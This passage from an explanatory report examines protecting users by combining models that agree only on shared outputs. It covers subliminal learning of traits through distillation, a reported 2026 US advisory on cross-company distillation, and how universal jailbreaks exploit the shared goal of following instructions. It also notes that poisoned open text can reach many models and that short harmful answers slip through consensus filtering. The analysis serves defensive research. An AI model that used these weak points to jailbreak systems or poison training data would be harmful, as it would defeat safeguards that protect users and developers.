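Choosing a different base model therefore greatly reduces the transfer but doesn't eliminate it. The transfer was still large in rare cases, including a 61-point rise for one student that shared neither property with its teacher.

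Separate ancestry gave less protection in another experiment by Tang and colleagues, where the student wrote ordinary text and was trained on the teacher's next-token probabilities. The teacher's preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The training data included the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, and removing those names from training sharply reduced the effect in related tests. Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but most of the evidence for it comes from smaller models and concerns harmless preferences. This evidence shows that models could come to share faults this way, but it doesn't establish how common shared faults are.

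Distillation between companies makes a model's ancestry hard to trace. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of training on the outputs of American models on an industrial scale. In a joint advisory, the agencies listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the sources and said the developers had collected billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They consider distillation central to how these companies develop their models.

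If the accusation is right, an operator who combines an American model with a Chinese one may be combining a model with another that was trained on its outputs. Jiang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, near the top of their range, and list training on other models' outputs as one possible cause. Training on the same sources of ordinary text could also explain the similarity. For copyright, a model could count as safe only if its training data excluded outputs from any model trained on the protected work, which few developers could verify.

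### Prompts that defeat many models

A universal jailbreak can work on models that share no poisoned training data and do not derive from a common model. Developers train their models towards the same goal, which is to follow a user's instructions unless the request is harmful, and a prompt that disguises the harm can exploit this in all of them. Training the models on separate data does little to prevent this, because the weakness comes from the training goal.

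The models' differences in wording still offer some protection. Suppose a prompt makes two models comply every time, and each writes a long harmful answer in its own words. If those answers overlap as little as in the earlier example with 100 choices, the keep-or-abstain rule returns a harmful answer with probability of only about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The event bound does not guarantee this, because both models' risk is 1. The system is also nearly as unlikely to return a harmless answer of that length, so the protection comes from abstaining on almost everything. A short harmful answer, such as one command that deletes a disk, could get through easily.

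### Why more overlap means less protection

A simple example shows why it is hard to have both independence and frequent answers. Suppose two models each draw from a common distribution with probability w, and otherwise write something the other would never write. Their overlap is w, so the keep-or-abstain rule answers with probability w, and every answer it returns comes from the common distribution.

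Suppose that 1% of the common part is harmful. With w = 0.2, the system abstains 80% of the time and returns something harmful in 0.2% of requests. With w = 0.9, it abstains 10% of the time but returns something harmful in 0.9% of requests. In both cases, 1% of the answers users receive are harmful. The system never passes on a fault that only one model has, however common that fault is.

Moving training data from the separate parts to the common part therefore makes the system more useful, but the guarantee no longer covers that data. In the image test of consensus sampling, for example, the same model served as both honest sources, so any flaw in it would have passed the check. CP-Fuse likewise began to copy long passages once the two halves of the data shared enough of the protected stories.

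The trade-off is less severe if the developer can choose what the models share. Training all the models on grammar, arithmetic and well-checked reference works does little harm and makes them agree more on ordinary text. Novels, code from strangers and recently edited web pages are better kept out of the shared data. Proposals to increase overlap by steering every model towards a common standard likewise depend on the standard being sound, since a fault in it would affect all the models.

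### Which separation protects against which harm

Developers can separate models in several ways, and each keeps out different things:

| Separation | What it keeps out of at least one model | What can still reach both |
|---|---|---|
| Shards of one dataset | Works and poison that are in only one shard | Quotations, translations, widely posted poison |
| Date | Works and attacks newer than the older model's data | Anything older |
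| Licence | Whole protected books | Quotations in open text, poisoned open text |
| Developer | Tampering by one company's staff or suppliers | Popular books, public web pages, outputs of a common teacher |

Separating models by training date is the most reliable method where it applies. A model whose training ended before a novel appeared cannot have been trained on the novel, a review of it or a translation. That is why passages from new books had tiny probabilities under Llama 3.1 70B. An older model also cannot have learned from a newer model's outputs. But an older model has no information about recent events, and using one offers no protection for the large majority of works, which already existed when it was trained. A new sequel is only partly protected, because the model may have learned about its characters from earlier books.

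Whether a text is openly licensed has little to do with whether it is safe to train on. Wikipedia is openly licensed and anyone can edit it, so a model trained only on open text may still have learned from poisoned data. Using models from different developers has almost the opposite strengths. It protects against a dishonest employee or a contaminated batch of purchased training data, which sharding the data within one company may not. However, several developers' models may have memorised the same bestseller.

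An operator worried about both copying and tampering could combine these methods, for example by checking a current model against an older one from another company. Each added difference makes it more likely that one of the models is clean, but usually makes them agree less often. None of the separations in the table protects much against ordinary mistakes, such as common security errors in code. Models learn these from thousands of unrelated examples, and any training set large enough to produce a model that programs well will contain many such examples.
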